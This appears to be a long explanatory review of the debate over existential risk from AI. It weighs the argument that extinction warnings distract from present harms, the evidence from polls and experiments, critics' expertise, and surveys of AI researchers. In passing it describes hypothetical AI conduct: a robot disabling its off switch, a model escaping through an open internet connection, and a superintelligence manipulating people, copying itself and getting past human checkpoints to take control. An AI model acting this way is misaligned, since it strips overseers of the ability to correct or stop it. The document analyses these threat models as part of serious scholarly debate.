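| 90% | 90% | 10% |

In the last row, the debunkers are completely right. The staff would have been frightened whether or not there was any danger, perhaps because they all read the same books at school, so their alarm is worthless as evidence. But your estimate only returns to the original 10%, not to zero. To push it below 10%, a critic would need to show that staff are more likely to sound the alarm when there is no danger than when there is, or argue directly that the danger is small.

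Seymour and Newport both argue against the warnings directly. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. Seymour argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat does. He thinks researchers describe it as wanting things because this helps them predict its behaviour, and then mistake the description for a real cause. He is right that the description doesn't prove anything about a machine's inner life, but the coffee robot in Russell's thought experiment doesn't need an inner life to disable its off switch.

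Kahane's test gives different results for different people. Employees who chose their careers because they believed in superintelligence would probably believe in it even if the evidence were weak, so their agreement is little evidence that they are right. Hinton's belief is harder to explain away, because he spent decades building neural networks and thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more until the systems of the early 2020s changed his mind. He seems to have responded to something he saw. But people also convert to religions late in life, so his reasons deserve more attention than the fact that he changed his mind.

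### The critics' motives

Critics of the warnings have interests too. Stephen Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, argues that most people who call AI dangerous "need it to be dangerous, because being dangerous makes them important". Messer co-founded Collective[i], which sells AI software, so by his own standard he also has an interest in the question. He claims that the story changed from lost jobs to extinction in late 2023, once the job losses failed to appear, but Amodei had debated Yudkowsky ten years earlier.

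It is easy to find a motive behind almost anyone's view of AI risk. LeCun and Huang run companies that could lose money if governments became alarmed about AI. Pinker has written two long books arguing that life is getting better, and an AI catastrophe would undercut that argument. Most people would also prefer to believe that they and their children are safe. These motives have no bearing on whether intelligence brings a desire for power, which Pinker was right to treat as a question about minds and machines.

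The test is again whether the critics would hold their view even if it were false. Distrust of large companies does not settle the question for writers on the left, since Seymour and Garrison Lovely share much the same suspicion of business but disagree about the danger from AI. Eight days before Jacobin ran Seymour's essay, it published *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (Jacobin, 2026), in which Lovely treats existential risks from AI as real and wants to reduce them by taking on the industry's power.

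Critics can also reject the warnings without questioning anyone's motives. Marcus thinks extinction by 2030 is an absurd fantasy and complains that the media's fixation on it has made things worse. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he defends Coxon against people who lied about how long he had worked at Anthropic or called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus thinks Coxon was in a good position to report what his colleagues believed, but that some of his other claims were speculation outside his expertise.

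## Do the warnings draw attention away from present harms?

Marcus's complaint about the media's fixation on extinction doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because even a sincere warning could take attention away from people AI is already hurting. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) lists fraud, sexual images of children, copyright breaches and deepfakes that subvert democracy as dangers that need urgent legislation.

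Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) adds a case that CNN reported in September 2026. That spring, an American military analyst used a chatbot to write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to board the ship, and planes had already taken off when officials checked the report and called off the operation. The danger came from people trusting an unreliable system, not from a superintelligence.

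The distraction argument holds that talk of extinction crowds out problems like these:

1. The public, legislators and funders have limited attention, time and money.
2. Talk of extinction from AI uses up some of it.
3. Much of what it uses would otherwise go to harms AI already causes.

Conclusion: present harms get less attention, time and money than they would if people talked less about extinction.

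Hardly anyone disputes premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 is a causal claim, and it could easily be false. The warnings might draw attention from sport or tax policy rather than from present harms, or they might bring new people into AI policy who then take up deepfakes as well. Critics usually go on to recommend less talk of extinction. Whether that is good advice also depends on how likely extinction is, since some distraction would be worth accepting if the danger were large.

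### A limited budget of attention

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay in *Noema*, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues explain how warnings of extinction might distract from present harms. They point out that governments pass only a certain number of laws each year, and that public discussion tends to gather around one subject at a time because people take cues from each other about what deserves attention. They claim that giving priority to extinction risk may make known harms harder to deal with, but not the reverse. For example, a ban on releasing models openly might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also make AI less transparent and help monopolies.

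The same example counts against the asymmetry, because an antimonopoly law that required companies to release their models would make it impossible to recall one that turned out to be dangerous. Richards and his colleagues also concede that discussing rogue AI could help by drawing policymakers' attention to AI safety, which is the opposite of what premise 3 claims.

They object to ranking the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, though they don't want research on existential risk to stop. They compare it to an asteroid strike, which people rightly spend little to prevent because it is so unlikely. But Toby Ord put the risk over the next century at one in ten for AI and one in a million for asteroids and comets. The comparison will persuade only someone who already thinks the risk from AI is tiny. They also compare the case for priority to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss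 outweighs everything else, however improbable it is. But Jones's case for heavy spending on a 1% risk doesn't depend on an infinite loss.

### Acemoglu's article and Alexander's replies

Two years earlier, Daron Acemoglu had made a cruder version of the argument in the *Washington Post*. He told readers to be afraid "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now", and to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". MIT News summarised his concerns as AI's existing effects on jobs, criminal justice and democratic debate.

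Scott Alexander quoted both passages in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* He objected that Acemoglu had inferred that AI won't be dangerous later because it is dangerous now. Nobody, he argued, would say that because climate change already contributes to wildfires, there is no need to worry about famine in 2100. Alexander also questioned Acemoglu's evidence about jobs, which came from a paper Acemoglu had co-written. The paper found that workplaces adopting AI hired fewer people for other work, but it found no discernible effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries.

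Alexander was right about the logic. His point about jobs was fair in 2021, but it did not rebut Acemoglu's other examples, and he agreed that China's use of AI to watch the Uyghurs was real and extremely bad.

Some of Alexander's readers suggested that Acemoglu had meant something more sensible, that if the public will worry about AI only so much, people who think the present harms are larger should want more of that worry to go to those harms. Alexander answered the next day in Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, using the distinction in economics between substitutes and complements. Two goods are substitutes if having more of one makes people want less of the other, and complements if it makes them want more. Concern about police brutality and concern about police faking evidence are probably complements, because each makes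 people more suspicious of the police. He could think of almost no other pair of causes that people treat as substitutes the way they treat present and future AI risks.

This is weak evidence, because campaigners may avoid attacking each other's causes in public, as Alexander himself suggests. His argument about money is better. Much of the funding for research on long-term AI risk came from donors who specifically wanted to prevent human extinction. If they gave up on AI, they would probably spend the money on pandemics or nuclear war, not on people who had lost their jobs. But this applies only to private donors. A legislative committee on AI has limited time, so the more it spends on superintelligence, the less it has for deepfakes.

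Acemoglu's view of AI has changed. In 2021 he wrote that its abilities involved nothing close to true reasoning. In August 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that anyone who still considers AI a "stochastic parrot", meaning a program that only recombines text it has seen, must have their head in the sand. He praised its mathematical proofs but also thought people should worry about job losses. This change of view removes one of his reasons for dismissing future harms, though he still has reasons to worry about present ones.

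### Are people the real danger?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the distraction argument and two other common objections as premises and conclusions. Risto Uuk, one of its seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

Researchers have examined four ways in which talk of extinction might distract from present harms: it could attract investment to AI, let technology executives dominate policy, help companies turn discussion toward the future, or lead politicians to legislate for machines that don't exist yet. They ask whether each has happened and whether extinction talk caused it. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. Marcus thinks a decade of alarm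 has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that too. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes, a present harm, and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks.

Swoboda and his colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept there may be some trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

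They call the next objection the argument from human frailty. On this view, AI threatens humanity only when people design it carelessly, use it recklessly or regulate it badly. We already have good reasons to correct those failings, and doing so would also deal with any existential risk, so there is little need to spend much on superintelligence. The report on the Chinese ship fits this argument well, as does Ball's account of the attack on Hugging Face. Ball relies on the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that the usual safeguards against hacking were off and that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball thinks that saying the model had "gone rogue" shifts responsibility away from the company.

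Swoboda and colleagues agree that correcting familiar human failings would reduce many serious risks, but they argue that people may still need research on superintelligence to find out which failings matter. An engineer who has never considered that an AI might try to escape has less reason to check for an open connection. They also doubt that every disaster requires a human failing. Several research groups might each act sensibly, yet their results could be dangerous when combined. A defender could call this a failure to cooperate, but if every accident counts as a human failing, the advice to reduce human failings is uninformative.

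In his reply to Acemoglu, Alexander noted that electricity also helps governments run surveillance states, but it has no aims of its own. A superintelligence would be a new kind of actor, and he wrote that "technology misusing itself is a novel problem".

### How many chances to stop?

The other objection is that even if a dangerous superintelligence is possible, people would have many chances to stop it. Pinker gave the shortest version in *Enlightenment Now*, where he imagined a malevolent, all-powerful Doomsday Computer: "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one." Richards and colleagues describe the later chances, which they call checkpoints. They argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and cables, so a superintelligence would want to keep humanity alive until machines could run the whole economy. People could reconsider at each major step toward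 full automation.

Swoboda and his colleagues think the checkpoints after someone has built a superintelligence would be unreliable, because it could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into networks and store copies of itself in many places. They see the decision whether to build it as a more promising checkpoint. But people would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop, and no leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in 2023.

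In listing what a superintelligence could do, they assume much of what Hanania disputes, since a machine that is better than people at persuasion still may not be able to persuade everyone. But a machine's dependence on humans also protects us less than Richards and his colleagues suggest, because a machine that needs electricians has a reason to keep them alive but not to leave them in charge.

Having many checkpoints helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose there are five, and each has a 50% chance of stopping a dangerous system. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. If all five depend on whether people realise that the system is dangerous, the chance could be as low as 50%.

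### What extinction headlines do to readers

The best direct test of the distraction argument is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They recruited 10,800 people for three online experiments in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

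Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

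The existential headlines worked as warnings. In February they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and in June by 0.25. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
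| The same | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change that large, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P-values because they were testing many hypotheses. Only the fall in perceived impact in May supports the distraction argument. Its P-value was just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and the fall did not recur in the larger study a few weeks later. The one clear result, from February, was in the opposite direction. Participants consistently considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

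These results make a large effect on individual readers unlikely, at least in the short run. But each participant saw only one set of headlines, on one occasion. A person can also rate deepfakes and extinction equally high, while newspaper editors have to choose which stories go on the front page. And the control group read no headlines, whereas in a newspaper an extinction story may replace a story about fraud.

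In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" happening at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding, regulation and the choice of experts.

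### Laws, grants and searches

Nobody can run the same experiment on governments. Erich Grunewald, whose work Swoboda and his colleagues draw on for much of their evidence, instead looked at what happened to present harms after extinction became a popular subject in spring 2023.

In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. The Ford Foundation also increased its funding for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years, and its August 2023 grant was $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. In Google searches, more interest in existential risk was associated with somewhat less interest in copyright but more in the Algorithmic Justice League. Most other effects were too small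 to distinguish from zero.

The clearest evidence that the warnings draw attention away from present harms was Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other meetings were better suited to present harms. A later British decision fits the distraction argument better, because an agency set aside a present harm to work on graver dangers. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so that it could concentrate on the most serious risks. Those were mainly crime and threats to national security, not a runaway superintelligence.

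Grunewald, who works in AI governance, considered each piece of his evidence weak. His data end only a few months after the warnings became prominent and come from a period when interest in all AI topics was growing, which makes distraction hard to detect. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month about AI risks, 90 of them on present harms, and a year later publish 300 a month, with 200 on present harms and 100 on extinction. Coverage of present harms has more than doubled, but the extinction stories could have either reduced it or added to it. If newspapers would otherwise have published 300 articles with 90% on present harms, the extinction stories displaced 70 articles on present harms. If they would have published only 200 with the same share on present harms, the extinction stories brought in 20 extra.

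Later studies suggest that extinction received little attention to begin with. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that 44% of reports by AI committees in US states discussed misinformation, 13% mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and none addressed AI pursuing its own goals. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists emphasized tangible problems such as misuse, misinformation and economic harm more than researchers did. Neither study measures what would have happened without the warnings, but a subject missing from the committees' reports is unlikely to have displaced much else in them.

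Companies can also neglect present harms for reasons unrelated to warnings about extinction. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on addiction to AI and the loss of skills, suggests that companies concentrate on harms that the law already covers and that are easy to identify and fix. Jacobin complains that students who let chatbots do their assignments come out with weaker memories and less ability to think critically. Companies might neglect that sort of harm because it is gradual and hard to measure.

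### Since the September wave

Before Coxon resigned, some campaigners thought extinction was a poor way to get attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They concluded that warnings of extinction had not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rose more when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, the warnings can't have drawn much attention away from present harms. But the September 2026 wave of warnings reached far more people than earlier ones, so results from 2024 and 2025 may no longer apply.

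No published experiment has repeated Hoes and Gilardi's test since then, but polls give a rough picture. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computing professor at the university, said they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans were still concerned about losing jobs to AI and wanted to slow its development without stopping it.

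According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Researchers could use this difference to test the argument that the warnings distract from present harms. If the argument is right, concern about bias, fraud and lost jobs should have fallen among liberals relative to conservatives over the same period, unless something else pushed it up.

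Because Coxon's posts appeared suddenly, researchers could also test this by comparing the number of hearings, investigations and news stories about present harms in the months before and after 8 September. They would need to look at both the total and its share of all attention to AI, because the total could rise even if extinction warnings were drawing attention away from present harms.

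## Does it matter that the critics are not specialists?

Gary Marcus complained that Jacob Coxon had speculated outside his expertise, and people often say the same of Pinker, Cowen and the other critics. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) named this fault in *Epistemic Trespassing*. Epistemic trespassers are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not. Ballantyne's main example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical researchers found no such effect, he accused them of fraud.

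### What a trespasser lacks

According to Ballantyne, an expert has enough evidence to answer a field's questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A trespasser lacks one or both. A psychologist could read every paper on how companies train language models and still not know which experiments to trust. A skilled engineer outside the leading companies lacks evidence, because those companies don't release their strongest models.

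People who judge questions outside their field tend to be confident because they assume that careful thinking works the same way everywhere, but research suggests that it doesn't. In one study, Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling peanuts in the street could not solve similar ones on paper at school. People also carry over habits that don't fit the new problem. Experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number, and one boy said it was easy because he only had to add. People working outside their field may not notice such mistakes, because those who lack the knowledge to get an answer right often lack the knowledge to see that it is wrong.

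Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer, and critics of AI risk have used versions of all three:

- **The other field has nothing to teach.** This is a good reason to ignore astrologers, and Cegłowski's comparison of AI believers with a cult works in a similar way. Ballantyne replies that it is easy to call a field worthless and much harder to know that it is.
- **The trespasser's own evidence settles the matter.** Pinker treats the paper-clip story like this when he calls it self-refuting. But if an argument is that conclusive, its author needs to explain why informed people are still disagreeing.
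- **The trespasser's skills transfer.** The best support for this is a record of good judgement in the new field. Pinker's record is mixed. He was right that capable machines would understand what people mean, but wrong to doubt that larger models would stop making simple blunders.

A trespasser's conclusion may still be true, but this gives the trespasser a reason to be less confident and to put some weight on other people's estimates. Doing so raises a very low estimate of the risk and lowers a very high one.

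### A question that belongs to several fields

Some questions need evidence or skills from more than one field. Ballantyne calls them "hybridized". His example is what killed the dinosaurs, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. The argument for AI catastrophe is at least as mixed:

| Premise | Fields with relevant evidence | Someone who knows part of it well |
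|---|---|---|
| 1. AI will exceed human ability | Computer science, psychology, economics | Pinker, on human intelligence |
| 2. Its goals may not be the intended ones | Machine learning, ethics | Christiano, on training from human feedback |
| 3. It could kill everyone or take control | Decision theory, biology, political science | Thorstad, on rational choice |
| 4. People may not solve this in time | Machine learning, economics, political science | Gans, on how companies compete |

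An economist can therefore be an expert on one premise and know little about the next. Acemoglu is a leading expert on how new technology affects productivity, but that expertise is of little help in judging whether training gives a model unwanted goals. Pinker begins with human motives, which he has studied for decades, but then makes claims about how engineers will build and test machines, which he has not studied.

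Ballantyne recommends that experts either learn the other field or hold confident opinions only on the parts of a question that fall within their own. An expert can also say what would follow if people in another field were right. Charles Jones does this when he calculates how much risk would be worth accepting, and anyone with an estimate of the actual risk can compare it with his answer.

Some of the people who warn of AI extinction risk are not specialists either. Alexander is a psychiatrist, and Bostrom and Ord are philosophers. Jones, whose model supports heavy spending on safety, is an economist. Eliezer Yudkowsky is self-taught and has no degree. A reader who dismisses Pinker for being a psychologist can't consistently accept an estimate on Alexander's authority, though either man's arguments may still be good.

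Who counts as a specialist also depends on how the field is defined. Yudkowsky has worked on alignment for more than twenty years, so he is an insider if the field is AI safety and an outsider if it is machine learning. The economics blogger Noah Smith made a similar objection to Ballantyne in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asking who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. If a field's insiders decide, they can define it so that every critic is a trespasser.

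In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley are more lenient than Ballantyne. They argue that trespassers often have the relevant skills and evidence, but also need a good sense of whom to defer to and how. They use "deference" to mean taking other people's opinions and the state of the debate very seriously. The obvious people to defer to about AI are the scientists who build it.

### The scientists disagree

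Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio think AI could endanger civilisation, and Stuart Russell has warned about it for years. In September 2026, Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, by the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), cites two estimates of the risk of extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

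On the other side, Yann LeCun has put the risk below 1%, and Melanie Mitchell and Andrew Ng have long been sceptics. Deferring to a single famous scientist can therefore lead to almost any estimate, so a survey of the whole field should be a better guide.

### Asking 2,778 researchers

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, wrote to everyone they could reach who had published the year before in any of six leading AI venues. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people answered, 15% of those who received the invitation. Each person got one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

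| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the question. The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high figures.

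The second row is odd because the people asked the narrower question, about losing control of AI, gave the higher median. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the numbers evidently depend on what the wording brings to mind.

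AI researchers had the most doubt about premise 3, which is also the premise Pinker attacks hardest. Grace and colleagues asked them how likely it was that some of the best AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median researcher thought less likely than not. Still, more than half of the researchers called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

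Later results, including the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, suggest that concern has not faded. Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of surveyed researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. The two questions differ too much to show how far opinion has moved.

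### Thomas Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In particular, respondents had to assume for some questions that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts.

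This is a fair criticism of one question, which was about how good or bad the results of such machines would be. It doesn't apply to the three questions in the table, which are about "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems" and don't assume that AI will reach any particular level. Their medians were the same or higher.

Dietterich's other complaint is more serious. He doubts that most respondents had carefully analysed the risk, and nobody asked them to defend their figures. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, objected that the questions don't specify how AI would cause extinction. Someone who answers "5%" may have a detailed scenario in mind or may only feel vaguely uneasy.

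Critics also suspect that worried people were more likely to reply. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Its best evidence is that the median was also 5% among people who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have joined to spread alarm. Even if only one in five of the people who didn't reply would have said 5% or more, about a quarter of the whole group would hold that view.

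According to the same page, nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote comments about other disasters, so headlines that give AI a 5% chance of wiping out humanity overstate the survey's result.

### Do AI researchers know the safety arguments?

Someone can be an expert on building AI without having studied the case for catastrophe. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people how well they knew certain ideas. Two thirds of the respondents were academic AI researchers, and about one in ten worked on AI safety.

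| Idea | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a basic statistical method | 2% |
| The alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising systems more capable than their supervisors | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |

Only 21% of these researchers knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, though Field's summary wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it. Most of them, then, had not studied the main argument for premise 3. Many were as unprepared as Pinker to judge that premise, or more so, since he has at least written about it.

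People who knew AI safety ideas tended to worry more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

Field's evidence for this is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Concern about AI could also lead people to learn about the concept, just as many theology students believed in God before they enrolled. Field also gave people a short passage to read, in some cases a warning by Russell, and could not show that any passage changed their views. With only about 22 readers for each passage, he could easily have missed a modest effect.

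People can accept the idea without knowing the term. About half of Field's respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, and 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The safety specialists, in turn, knew somewhat less than the others about standard machine-learning methods, but only about ten of them took part, so this is weak evidence at most.

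### Does building AI make people good at forecasting it?

Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million reward. AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in about three years. The researchers also expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals.

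Their forecasts also depended heavily on the wording of the questions. They gave machines an even chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Estimates of small risks may be even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Karger and others in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning.

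AI researchers badly underestimated how fast their own field would move. This weakens any argument that relies on their estimates, whether it is meant to reassure people or alarm them. It doesn't show that the researchers also underestimated the danger, because faster progress in mathematics is little evidence of what goals a machine would have.

Some people in the field have done better over short periods. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a group of mostly junior AI professionals was mostly right about how models would score that year on tests related to AI research. Three quarters of the group gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people would lead to something as bad as extinction. In Ballantyne's terms, though, predicting the fate of humanity is very far from their daily work, unlike predicting next year's test scores. Superforecasters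 have a good record on many kinds of question but know less about AI.

Deciding what to do about a risk takes another skill. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) describes a rule that people in dangerous occupations such as aviation follow: the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He complains that well-qualified commentators on AI forget this. A computer scientist may be right that a catastrophe is improbable but wrong to conclude that it needs no attention.

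Asking AI models cannot settle the matter yet either. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the first question in the table above. Models are trained on what people write, including reports of earlier surveys, so their answers are not an independent check on human opinion.

AI Impacts argues that surveying researchers is still somewhat useful, because the results refute the old claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. The surveys are good evidence that serious concern is common among people who understand the technology, but they don't reliably show whether the risk is 1% or 20%. Deferring to AI researchers would therefore rule out Pinker's dismissiveness and Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but leave most of the range between them open.

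### What Timothy Gowers says he doesn't know

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who has won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, has no training in AI safety. In the summer of 2026 another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, won the same medal and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. He then asked Gowers to join the scientific advisory panel of his new Mathematical AI Safety Institute.

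Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, says he agreed to address the question "not because I am an expert" but because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He had always worried more about climate change and had thought about it much more. He admits that he had avoided the subject of AI risk, partly because he feared what he would have to do if his estimate were high. If he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he wasn't sure he could face his small grandson without trying to reduce the risk.

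Gowers describes arguments on large subjects as layered. The bottom layer contains the objections that occur to people at once, and above it are the standard replies, then the answers to those replies, and so on. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in which he mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. The recording never appeared, and he thinks this was probably because his arguments came from the bottom layer and did not interest Yudkowsky.

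In the same layering, Pinker's objection that an intelligent machine would understand its instructions belongs at the bottom. The reply that it might understand them and not care is one layer up. Thorstad's argument is higher still. He accepts that power is useful to most agents and asks how far they would go to get it. A higher layer isn't always closer to the truth, because people can build elaborate replies on a bad assumption. But a critic who stops at the bottom layer has not yet shown that the replies fail.

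Gowers shows one of the habits Ballantyne describes, which is claiming that skills transfer between fields. He agrees with Tsimerman that mathematicians' training makes them well suited to help with AI safety, though they have little record in it so far. His approach to the question is easier to defend, because Ballantyne thinks people may properly investigate questions outside their field as long as they don't hold confident opinions about them. Gowers reads the other side's book, reports his earlier mistakes and says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position.

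His example and the others suggest that comment from outside a field is most useful when the writer:

- says which premise is in dispute and brings knowledge that bears on it, as Acemoglu does with productivity;
- says which figures come from someone else, as Jones does with the risk of extinction;
- answers the best-known replies as well as the original claim;
- works with people from the other fields involved, as the philosopher Seth Lazar did with two technical researchers in a sceptical essay, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan's *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023);
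- predicts something that other people can check, as Pinker did in 2022, even though he turned out to be wrong.

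## How do futurists and researchers answer their critics?

### Lists of objections

AI safety researchers have heard some objections so often that they have published lists of them, with answers. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) quotes Stuart Russell on how technical audiences react when they first hear about the risk. Some listeners deny that there is a real problem. Others accept the problem but say nobody should work on it, because it has no solution or because something else matters more. Still others propose a quick fix, such as keeping the machine in a box or leaving out "human" goals like self-preservation. Russell calls some of these responses wishful thinking, but he takes other objections seriously and says a few of the quick fixes come close to the real problem.

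Yampolskiy's own list has 35 objections in six groups:

| Group | Objections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | 5 | Present harms matter more |
| Technical | 13 | A machine that capable would not make dumb mistakes |
| AI safety | 5 | Nobody can do useful safety work yet |
| Ethics | 4 | If machines are smarter, let them win |
| Bias | 6 | Most AI researchers aren't worried |
| Miscellaneous | 2, plus "other arguments" | Regulation will prevent the problems |

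A list like this saves time, because someone who thinks a superintelligence would be too clever to misread an order can find that objection in the technical group and go straight to the reply. In Gowers's terms, the list sets out the bottom two layers of the argument, so a critic who has read it can start higher up. The headings also make gaps easier to see, since none of them covers Cowen's argument that markets would reflect a coming catastrophe.

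The answers are short, though, and some of them don't address the objection. Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, says that doomsday scenarios depend on a long series of ifs, and that a failure at any point "would negate the apocalypse". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey with the same main title, reply that he is wrong because AI is already harmful and becomes more dangerous as it grows more sophisticated. But Shermer's objection was about extinction, not harm in general. They could have answered that his objection applies to one route to disaster at a time, and that other routes add to the risk.

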